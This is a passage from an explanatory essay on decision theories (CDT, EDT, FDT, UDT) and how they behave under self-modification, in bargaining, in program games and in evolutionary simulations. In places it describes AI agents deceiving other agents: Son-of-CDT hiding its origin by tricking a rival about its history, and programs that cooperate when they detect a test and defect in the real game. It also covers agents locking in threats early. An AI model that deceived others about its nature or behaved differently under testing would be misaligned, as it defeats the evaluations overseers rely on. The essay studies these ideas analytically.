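2. Its effective policy, eff(π), includes none. There is nothing left to replace, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
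3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. For every self-modifying policy, there is therefore an equally good policy without self-modification. UDT 1.1 chooses a policy with the highest expected utility, so it never strictly prefers one that modifies itself.

In Newcomb's problem, this means a UDT agent gains nothing by rewriting itself to always take one box, because it can take one box without the rewrite. The theorem still allows it to rewrite itself when two policies are tied. Policy Fairness leaves out ordinary benefits of a rewrite, such as thinking faster.

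Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches" and describe this one as "not very satisfying". A UDT 1.1 agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They want a result that meets what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which says an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions.

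UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it chooses each response separately, while unsure of the others. But it can get stuck pressing the red button twice, as in the earlier example, and would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called *Policy Coordination*: if a whole policy is at least as good as the one the agent follows, then each response in that policy, considered alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual response. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better overall, even though a single green press looks worse to an agent that expects its other press to be red.

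Suppose that both assumptions hold and that a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers to solder. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy, in which it only pretends to solder, is exactly as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, pretending must then look at least as good as soldering when the agent compares the two actions, which contradicts the strict preference.

Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this proof either. The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". In a third theorem, the agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but needn't know which actions that self will choose. But the restrictions are severe. Each self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger another self-modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future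 choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move.

A tiling theorem also doesn't show that an agent acts well. In the earlier example, an agent burned $10 because its builders had given it a poor prior. That agent would see no reason to rewrite itself, since burning the money is the best policy according to that prior. The danger is greater for an agent that hasn't had time to think, because its earliest beliefs about mathematics can be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues therefore want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever that benefits it.

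They illustrate the idea with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased by an unknown amount, with every degree of bias equally likely. The predictor shows the agent several practice tosses before the real one. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate h, the probability of heads. Paying is then worth

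(1 − h) × $100 − h × $10

so the agent pays if h is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen in the practice tosses, the agent ignores them and pays, as it would with a fair coin. The agent updates on the practice tosses exactly when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a similar result is possible for agents that learn by calculating, but they haven't proved one.

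### The $9.99 demand

If Son-of-CDT is stable, any weakness it has could be permanent. Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen argued about this on Facebook in 2018. Cohen agreed with Yudkowsky's institute on most other points, but was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent causal decision theorist with the right goals would turn out well. He recognised that it would soon stop being a CDT agent, but if it chose to hand power to a successor, he was willing to trust the successor too.

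Yudkowsky answered that a CDT agent might be safe for a limited task if it thought only about a narrow range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. Otherwise, an agent following a logical decision theory (LDT, a family that includes TDT, FDT and UDT) could take nearly everything from it. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky claimed that the LDT agent could refuse any offer below $9.99 from the CDT agent or any successor the CDT agent built.

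Suppose that by Monday an LDT agent has worked out how the CDT agent will rewrite itself on Tuesday, and that the game takes place on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the CDT agent expects the LDT agent to refuse anything below $9.99, and sees no way to change this. Its possible successors are worth

Offer $9.99: $0.01

Offer $5: $0

So it builds a successor that gives in. The LDT agent made its demand because it foresaw this. If the CDT agent's reasoning had led it to build a successor that insisted on an even split, the demand would have earned the LDT agent nothing, and the LDT agent would have had no reason to make it. The CDT agent doesn't count this as a reason to build such a successor, because its choice on Tuesday can't cause anything on Monday.

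Cohen asked whether an unbounded agent could foresee all this and make itself unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would predict that the later rival would ignore the attempt. This step is less secure than the Monday case. A rival that meets a stubborn successor loses $5 by refusing an even split, but it has to refuse so that CDT agents who foresee the refusal won't build stubborn successors. Whether it could keep to this policy depends on which agent commits first.

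Cohen then asked which agents would count as successors. These can't be all the agents created after some CDT agent existed, since there have already been human causal decision theorists. He asked whether an LDT machine would also get only one cent if its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen answered that it could be "literally anything", because the best successor depends on which rivals it is likely to meet. If LDT agents would treat some type of agent fairly, a CDT agent would build that type.

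This objection seems strong if LDT agents judge others by their present programs, because a CDT agent can cause its successor to have whatever program those agents favour. Yudkowsky's argument needs them to judge by origin as well, so that they could treat two identical programs differently because of who wrote them. To do that, they must know the origin. Linda Linsefors pointed out that Son-of-CDT would try to hide its history, for instance by tricking the LDT agent into believing it had always followed something like LDT. Leaving the other agent unsure might be enough.

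In an earlier online discussion of the same problem, someone suggested that a very powerful rival could still discover an agent's origin by inferring the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulating history up to the agent's creation. Others replied that quantum events appear to be truly random, and that such a simulation wouldn't tell the rival which part of the universe it was in. A more ordinary threat is that a rival on Earth might have kept old copies of the agent's program.

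Cohen's remaining objection was that the first superintelligent agent could prevent any rival from arising. He admitted that relying on this would be "a good deal of capitulation", since it leaves the successor exploitable in principle. The objection also may not cover rivals that already exist elsewhere, such as the alien-built machines that participants in the earlier discussion had in mind. An agent on Earth might meet these long after defeating all its local competitors.

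### Like values or like probabilities?

Wei Dai reposted the exchange in a later online discussion. That discussion began with the question of why researchers at the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute was then called, had thought it so important to solve decision theory first, even though they expected an early AI to find and repair its own flaws.

One commenter answered that decision theory is probably more like values than like beliefs about facts. Intelligent agents can agree on all the facts and still keep different goals, and on this view they can also keep different decision theories. The commenter's evidence was that CDT agents and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agents.

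Another commenter found this extremely unlikely, and asked whether greater intelligence would at least lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. The reply was that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate with copies, but the rewritten agents would still differ from the successors of EDT agents. Someone added that the rewritten CDT agents would cooperate only with twins whose choices their commitment could influence.

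The commenter who had objected to the comparison with values then conceded that convergence would be incomplete, but proposed probability theory as a better comparison. Two people who start with different priors usually come to agree as they see more evidence, but someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it. People therefore converge within classes, depending on what they ruled out at the start. The commenter guessed that all actual minds would fall into a single class of decision theories, but wasn't very confident because nobody had studied the question. Values may not be entirely fixed either, because real minds represent their values only partly and have to reason about what they want.

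The comparison with probability fits Son-of-CDT quite well. A CDT agent in effect gives zero weight to any dependence that isn't causal, and it passes that zero weight on to its successor when it rewrites itself. More intelligence will help it trace the causal effects of the rewrite, but won't make it count any other kind of dependence. The comparison gives less support to the guess about a single class. Shared evidence brings people with different priors closer together because they agree on how it bears on the hypotheses, but a CDT agent and an EDT agent can agree about every forecast and payoff in Newcomb's problem and still judge a rewrite differently.

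An agent might also change its decision theory because it comes to think the theory is mistaken, as people do when an argument persuades them. Unlike a rewrite that its current theory recommends, this kind of change could lead a CDT agent to a theory other than Son-of-CDT. Dai had hoped that an early AI would settle decision theory this way, by doing good philosophy. He worried more that it would make subtle mistakes, such as weakening its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long, than that it would end up with CDT or Son-of-CDT.

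Yudkowsky argued in 2012 against leaving philosophical problems to an AI. In his view, they are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and someone who knew the procedure could probably work out the answer with little computing power. If he is right, a programmer who doesn't know which decision theory is correct can't be confident of having built a machine that will find it by reflection.

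## What happens when agents with these theories meet?

In most of the problems so far, one agent chooses while the predictor or blackmailer follows a fixed rule. When two agents both choose, each may try to work out what the other will do, and the outcome depends on how both reason.

The simplest case is the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT. The table shows what one twin wins.

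| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. A CDT agent defects to get the extra $1,000 because it can't affect its twin, so CDT twins get only $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates because doing so is evidence that its twin will too. An FDT agent treats both choices as the output of one function, so it compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection and cooperates.

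EDT and FDT can disagree when the players' choices match for some reason other than a shared decision procedure. Suppose two strangers tend to act alike only because a drug in the local water makes people generous. An EDT agent that can't tell whether it has drunk the water would still treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other player will cooperate. An FDT agent would treat the drug like the smoking lesion and defect.

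### How alike must two agents be?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that the players needn't be twins. If everyone in such a game is rational and has the same information, they will all reach the same answer, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Everyone does better if they all cooperate, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. Oesterheld explains that "super" here means inclusive, as in "superorganism". Hofstadter denied that the argument needs any strange causation. Schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 all get 39, though they don't choose what the answer is.

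A causalist can accept that all rational players will give the same answer and still say that the answer is "defect". The argument for cooperation also requires the players to be alike in the right way. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it at least controversial that similar ability is enough.

Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who hopes to do better by deciding that the rational rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to make an exception for Dana, and then everyone would defect.

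The similarity needed to make cooperating the better choice depends on the payoffs. Let r be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's own, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is better if r is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In that version, r has to be above 2/3 for cooperating to be better. With more players, a weaker connection can be enough. In the game where each of twenty players can give every other player $2 or keep $5, cooperating is better if it raises each other player's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. An EDT agent can count any correlation towards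 these thresholds, but an FDT agent counts only the part that comes from shared reasoning.

Differences matter only if they affect that reasoning. Oesterheld gives a lost childhood memory, greater skill at basketball and a letter printed in another typeface as examples of harmless differences. But if the other nineteen players are known to mock superrationality, an agent that cooperates on superrational grounds learns nothing from doing so about what they will do. For the same reason, an FDT agent defects against someone it knows to be a CDT agent. Oesterheld thinks people on Earth are seldom similar enough for superrationality to apply.

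Even similar agents may fail to cooperate if one has enough computing power to simulate the other. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the stronger agent treats what it has learned as fixed and defects. The weaker agent foresees this and defects too.

An FDT agent may also not know whom it is facing. Suppose a fraction f of its opponents always defect and the rest reason exactly as it does. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is worth (1 − f) × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so the agent cooperates unless f is above 99.9%. The players who always defect average $1,000 more than the cooperators in the same population. Yudkowsky compared such a player to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it, and argued that its winnings don't make it rational because it can't adapt to more complex situations. Still, a selfish person choosing a player for this one game would choose one that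 always defects.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other don't have to guess whom they are facing. In a *program game*, two people each submit a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses for its owner. A *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs where neither owner could do better by changing only their own program.

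The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, two CliqueBots earn 3 each. Any other program gets at most 1 against CliqueBot, so two CliqueBots form an equilibrium. However, this equilibrium is fragile, because two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other.

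Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. CliqueBot doesn't settle the dispute between decision theories, because even a causal decision theorist can submit one, since the submitted code causes the other program's response. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this approach requires the owners to be rational but doesn't specify how the programs themselves should reason.

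Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, which is waiting for a proof in turn. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which also lay behind the mistake in the five-and-ten problem:

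1. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. If B is provable, A is true for the same reason. Peano arithmetic can prove both of these conditionals, since they only describe what the programs do.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half. So Peano arithmetic proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
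4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The argument assumes that each program has the other's real code and runs as written. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will too. The two programs can be written in different languages and use different axioms, provided both sets of axioms prove everything that some suitable shared system proves.

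The programs also need enough time to find the proof. According to Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two FairBots that search only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low for them to complete any proofs, they defect. How high it must be is an open problem, according to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026).

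Whether two programs cooperate can depend on which statement they try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the name CupodBot for a program that cooperates *unless* it proves that the other will defect. The paper proves that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of two programs also swaps their actions. Two FairBots with a high enough limit cooperate, so two CupodBots with the same limit defect, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. When a FairBot meets a CupodBot with the same limit, the FairBot defects and the CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked these results with the proof assistant Lean.

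FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

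A program can also run its opponent's code. If both programs did only this, the simulations would never end, so Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates without simulating 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and makes the same move. When it plays against itself, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that cooperates without simulating, and every copy above it then cooperates too. An opponent that always defects earns 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 on average, which is slightly more than it could get from FairBot but far less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

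### When agents see only part of each other

In practice, reading code is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but analysing it proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* treats proof-based programs as one formal version of logical decision theory, but says that people find it much harder to cooperate this way because they can only guess at one another's algorithms.

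Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other program sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. For example, if each player tests the other's program beforehand, a program that can tell a test from the real game can cooperate in the test and then defect. In their experiments, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that could be stable.

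The same limits apply to FDT agents. An FDT agent may be willing to cooperate with anyone who reasons as it does, but it needs some way to recognise such agents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has language models play games of this kind.

### Committing first

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game of chicken involves a sharper conflict, because each driver wants the other to swerve. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver pays the other $10. If both swerve, no money changes hands, and if neither does, they crash and lose $1,000 each.

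An updating agent will swerve if it works out that the other driver will go straight. A UDT agent that expects such an opponent can therefore adopt the policy of going straight whatever it observes. This policy puts the UDT agent first in logical time, and it wins $10.

Now suppose that two UDT agents meet. Let p be each agent's prior probability that the other will look first and make the best reply, rather than having already committed to going straight. An opponent that looks first goes straight against a driver who is going to swerve, so the policies are worth

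Go straight: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1,000

Swerve: −$10

Going straight is better if p is above 99/101, or about 98%. If both agents start with a higher p, both commit to going straight and they crash. As the cars approach each other, each agent can see that the other isn't going to swerve, but it keeps going straight because its policy is still the best by its prior.

A more careful policy is to go straight unless the other driver has already committed. This avoids the crash, but an opponent that foresees it can commit and win $10, so each agent has a reason to reject this policy. Exact copies that know they are copies avoid this problem because they know they will choose the same policy. They compare both swerving with both crashing, and swerve. The danger is greatest for agents that can model each other but don't see their policies as linked.

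Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the general pattern for agents that care only about consequences and not, for example, about whether their present options result from somebody's earlier threats. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to others' credible threats. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Together they would do better if everyone thought for longer first, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest. Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

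Agents can fight even if each means only to resist bullying. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different standards of fairness. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they have $100 to divide, but the first agent has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent $33.33 and the second $66.67. If each insists on the share its own standard gives it, they demand $116.67 in total, and each regards the other as the bully.

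Kokotajlo argues that even agents this clever might not see the disaster coming, because the pressure to commit early could make them decide before they have thought of the better policy. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, but he points out that human commitments are weak, whereas a program can make a binding one by altering its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding.

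Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) is more optimistic. But it also describes two sides that each commit to a severe threat before looking, then discover that the other has done the same.

### Choosing without looking

Demski argues the difficulty is more basic than bullying. When a UDT agent meets agents that update, it can often set the terms and leave them to respond. When it meets another UDT agent, each chooses its policy before taking account of the other's choice. He compares this to writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate.

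Agents that update may also have to choose at the same time, but they can use what they have learned about how others behave. A UDT agent can adopt a policy that responds to experience, but it has to choose that policy using its prior. The two-button problem was easy for UDT 1.1 because one agent with one prior was coordinating with itself. Two separately built agents have no reason to share a prior. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash, and its author, Soto, knows of no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on beliefs that let them coordinate.

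A UDT agent also wants to choose early, so that others have to take its policy into account. Demski says two such agents are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing early leaves each agent less time to think, even though a whole policy is more complicated than a single act and so harder to choose.

Demski thinks that agents can't coordinate without some kind of learning, even in a game they will play only once. An agent can forecast such a game by examining smaller versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These versions come earlier in logical time, so the agent can treat them as previous rounds and reward or punish its opponent for what it did in them.

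FairBot resembles *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. In the usual mathematical model of FairBot, a statement counts as provable at a given stage if it has held at every earlier stage. At the first stage, there are no earlier stages at which cooperation could have failed, so both FairBots cooperate. They cooperate at the second stage because both cooperated at the first, and so on.

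Repetition can make cooperation stable. Suppose a player in Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma values each round at γ times the one before. Cooperating forever with a grim-trigger player is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is at least as good if γ is 1/3 or more.

But repetition makes many other outcomes stable too. According to a group of results called the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In this game, that minimum is 1. One player could therefore cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, so that the first averages 1.5 and the second 3.5. The first player keeps cooperating because, if it defects, the second will defect in every round from then on,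 leaving the first with 1 per round. It is also an equilibrium for both players to defect in every round.

The players therefore still have to choose an equilibrium. If each aims for the one it slightly prefers, their combined choices may not form an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms usually end up at mutual defection in both repeated games and program games. Treating a single game as a repeated one makes cooperation possible, but doesn't determine which form it takes or ensure that the agents achieve it.

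### No best player

One reply to Demski was that UDT can't be expected to solve this problem, because no player is best in every multiplayer game. The success of a strategy, or of any method for choosing one, depends on which other players exist.

Two simple opponents illustrate this. The first always defects. The second checks what a program does against the first, and cooperates with it only if it cooperates there. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, a program that defects against the first opponent gets 1 from it and at most 1 from the second. A program that cooperates with the first opponent gets nothing from it, but can get 4 from the second by defecting. Cooperating with the first opponent, usually a mistake, can therefore give a higher average payoff if more than a quarter of opponents are of the second kind. Barasz and colleagues also found several obstacles to defining a best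 program, even within a limited class that includes FairBot and PrudentBot.

A similar problem arises in chicken between ordinary opponents. Committing to go straight is best against a driver who will yield, but it causes a crash if the other driver has already committed to going straight. The problem is therefore not limited to opponents like the second one, which may seem unfair because it responds to what a program would do in another game.

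Demski agrees that no strategy works against everyone, but he doesn't think this excuses UDT. A single agent in an uncertain world can't find a policy that works in every possible world either, but it can find the best one given its uncertainty. Standard game theory offers no equally satisfying answer for multiple agents, since it assumes players somehow know which equilibrium they are in. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT works equally well whether there is one agent or several. This is plausible for twins, but FDT has no agreed way to choose between equilibria when agents differ.

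### Proposed remedies

Some proposals aim to reduce the losses from disagreements. Arbital describes a $10 ultimatum game with a responder who sometimes refuses low offers. If the responder accepts $4 with probability 83%, the proposer expects to keep 0.83 × $6 = $4.98. If the responder accepts $3 with probability 71%, the proposer expects to keep 0.71 × $7 = $4.97. Either way, the proposer would do slightly better by offering half.

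A responder who extended this rule would accept a single cent a little less than half the time, so demanding $9.99 would earn the proposer less on average than an even split. If two players honestly disagree about what is fair, they lose only part of the money on average, such as $1.70 when the proposer thinks she deserves $6. But the rule doesn't deter a proposer who committed to her demand without considering how the responder would react. It also requires the responder to know what an even split is, and the two bargaining solutions can give different answers.

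Another proposal makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Each side then confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can take the others' decisions into account. This could prevent some conflicts between commitments made without knowledge of each other, but it might start a new race over the confirmations, and it protects only agents that adopt the protocol.

Agents could also promise to cooperate if the other side makes the same promise. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that such promises can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. But the agents have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and differently designed agents may have incompatible ways of making commitments.

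Levine describes an approach by Oesterheld and Conitzer called *safe Pareto improvements*, in which the agents' owners change the game so that no owner does worse, without needing to predict how the agents will play. In chicken, for example, the owners might fit bumpers that reduce the cost of a crash from $1,000 to $100, but instruct their agents to drive as if it were still $1,000. If the agents drive as they would have before, a crash costs both owners less and every other outcome stays the same. The owners still have to agree on the change, and each has to trust that the other's agent won't drive more aggressively because crashes are cheaper.

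Demski suggests that agents could learn when to be updateless instead of relying on a fixed prior. If their experience gave them similar views of what might have happened, their policies might be more likely to be compatible. He says it is unclear whether this would help several agents coordinate, and that the solution may have to be quite different from UDT.

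## Would one theory come to dominate among agents that many people build?

Even if no decision theory is best against every opponent, one could become far more common than the rest. Builders might choose it, or training might produce it without anyone intending it. Agents that follow it might earn more than their rivals and take over more of the work, or builders might copy it after seeing it succeed. These routes might favour different theories, because a builder cares how her own agent does, training reinforces whatever earns rewards during training, and success in competition depends on which other agents are around.

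### Two designers with hidden code

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai posed a puzzle. A powerful being asks two people, both at least as skilled as Yudkowsky and Nesov, to design an AI each. The AIs first face problems such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging alone. Then they play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other, and neither can see the other's source code. Each designer's reward is her own AI's total score.

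A designer wants an AI that takes one box and pays the predictor in the problems the AIs face alone. In the final game, though, the other AI can't read her AI's code, so building hers to cooperate won't cause the other to cooperate. Dai thought it rational for two people to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, so he concluded that the designers should make their AIs defect too, even if this meant adding an exception to how the AIs normally decide.

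He disliked the exception and looked for a rule that wouldn't need one. He suggested that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted when she wrote it. If she followed TDT, her AI would behave like a TDT agent. If she followed CDT, her AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in the final game, much as Son-of-CDT would.

Several commenters answered much as Hofstadter had. They argued that the two designers' choices aren't independent, because the designers are in the same position and Dai had used one argument to predict what both would do. One commenter added that even a TDT agent defects if it suspects that the other designer has secretly included an exception.

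Dai answered by imagining a designer with a brain lesion that makes him defect without realising why, but leaves his programming skills intact. If everyone else builds cooperators, his AI defects and takes their money. A commenter replied that this designer is just lucky, and that nobody can get the same advantage by deciding to defect.

Suppose 100 designers each enter one AI, the AIs meet in random pairs with the payoffs of the twin dilemma, and only one AI defects. Each cooperator has a 1 in 99 chance of meeting the defector, so its expected payoff is 98/99 × $1,000,000, or about $989,900. That is far more than the $1,000 each AI would get if all of them defected, but the defector gets $1,001,000.

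Dai accepted that a world full of AIs like his would do worse than a world full of TDT agents. But he argued that within a single world, his kind of AI can't do worse than a TDT agent if nobody can tell them apart. He came to think that cooperation between the human designers was possible, though unlikely. The dispute is therefore about how the builders reason, rather than the AIs. A builder who considers only what her design will cause builds a defector, while one who thinks her rival is reasoning just as she is may build a cooperator.

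Dai also denied that the AIs could cooperate merely because each expected all advanced AIs to converge on the same theory. He thought they would also need proof of each other's code. If the expectation alone persuaded most AIs to cooperate, a builder could profit by secretly making one that didn't.

### When cooperators can recognise each other

Agents may have some way of telling what kind of agent they have met, even if they can't read its code. The following calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how much this could matter. Suppose agents meet in random pairs to play the twin dilemma. A share x of them are conditional cooperators, which cooperate with any agent they take for one of their own kind and defect against the rest. They always recognise each other, but they mistake a defector for a cooperator with probability e. The average winnings are

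Conditional cooperators: x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × (1 − e) × $1,000

Defectors: x × e × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The conditional cooperators do better when

x > e / (999 × (1 − e))

If cooperators mistake half of the defectors for their own kind, they need to be only 0.1% of the population to do better than the defectors. If they mistake 99% of the defectors, they need to be 9.9%. They can make so many mistakes and still do better because mutual cooperation is worth a thousand times as much as mutual defection. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1, the condition becomes x > e / (2 × (1 − e)). At e = 0.5, the cooperators have to be more than half the population, and if e is 2/3 or higher, they can't do better at any share.

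The calculation treats e as fixed, but defectors have a reason to raise it by imitating cooperators. Each percentage point they add to e earns them another $10,000 × x per game on average, so imitation pays best when cooperators are common. If the imitation becomes perfect, a defector always wins $1,000 more than a cooperator in the same population, and cooperation dies out if the more successful type keeps spreading. Cooperators can respond by using stricter tests, but they may then fail to recognise some other cooperators.

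The cooperators in the calculation don't have to follow FDT. They could be EDT agents, or simple programs like CliqueBot that a causal decision theorist wrote. Competition of this kind selects for behaviour, and several theories can produce the same behaviour.

### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020) simulated this kind of competition in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. In the main experiment, 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 1. A third of the agents always defected, as CDT agents would, a third always cooperated, and the rest followed FDT. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time.

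The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. Their expected payoff in the first generation was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also changed 0.1% of the agents to a random type. FDT agents took over the population.

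FDT agents took over because the signals were informative enough. When the signals were right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, they eventually became dominant. They did so even when CDT agents started as a large majority, but only because random changes of type kept adding FDT agents. Without these changes, the population stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent. While FDT agents are rare, they judge that even a friendly signal probably comes from a defector, so they defect. They lose nothing by doing this until the two groups are about equal in size, when they begin to cooperate.

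Topper concludes that FDT can do better than CDT in this environment but never worse. But the simulation keeps the accuracy of the signals fixed during each run, so defectors can't evolve to look like FDT agents. If they could, the signals might become too unreliable for cooperation to be worthwhile.

In a second experiment, 3,000 agents faced Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT agents took over quickly, and after 200 generations they dominated even a population that had begun with only CDT agents. Topper then tried six runs with random payoffs and a random accuracy above 50%. FDT quickly became dominant in three of them, including one where the predictor was right only 69% of the time. When the payoffs and accuracy don't justify one-boxing, FDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do, so neither type has an advantage.

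CDT survived in a third game, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents. But Topper's CDT agents ignored one another when they estimated the average, and he admits that this is a rather shallow model of how they would reason.

In a comment on *Found Paper*, a 2023 LessWrong post by the gears to ascension that links to the study, jacob_cannell complained that Topper had compared FDT only with "the obviously inferior CDT" and not with EDT. Topper left EDT out because of its problems and unpopularity. The complaint is fair for the prisoner's dilemma, where EDT agents would also cooperate with one another and probably spread for the same reason. It is weaker for the transparent boxes, because an EDT agent that sees the money takes both boxes.

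Another commenter replied with a simpler example. A perfect predictor puts either $1 or $100 in a transparent box. If an agent would take $1 on seeing it, the predictor puts in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If the agent would leave the $1, these probabilities are reversed. EDT agents take whatever they see and average 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99. FDT agents leave the $1, take the $100 and average $99. jacob_cannell answered that an agent already looking at $1 does better to take it.

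That answer relies on Schwarz's test, which compares agents in the same situation. A process that copies agents in proportion to their average earnings effectively uses Demski's test, so it would favour agents that leave the $1. Topper hoped that simulations would help settle what it means to be rational, but a causalist can accept all their results and still distinguish useful dispositions from rational acts.

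### What trial and error teaches

The same commenter said that mainstream machine learning assumes EDT. Some of its standard algorithms, however, learn to behave more like CDT agents. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earned the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a common type of learner that estimates what each action earns and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate.

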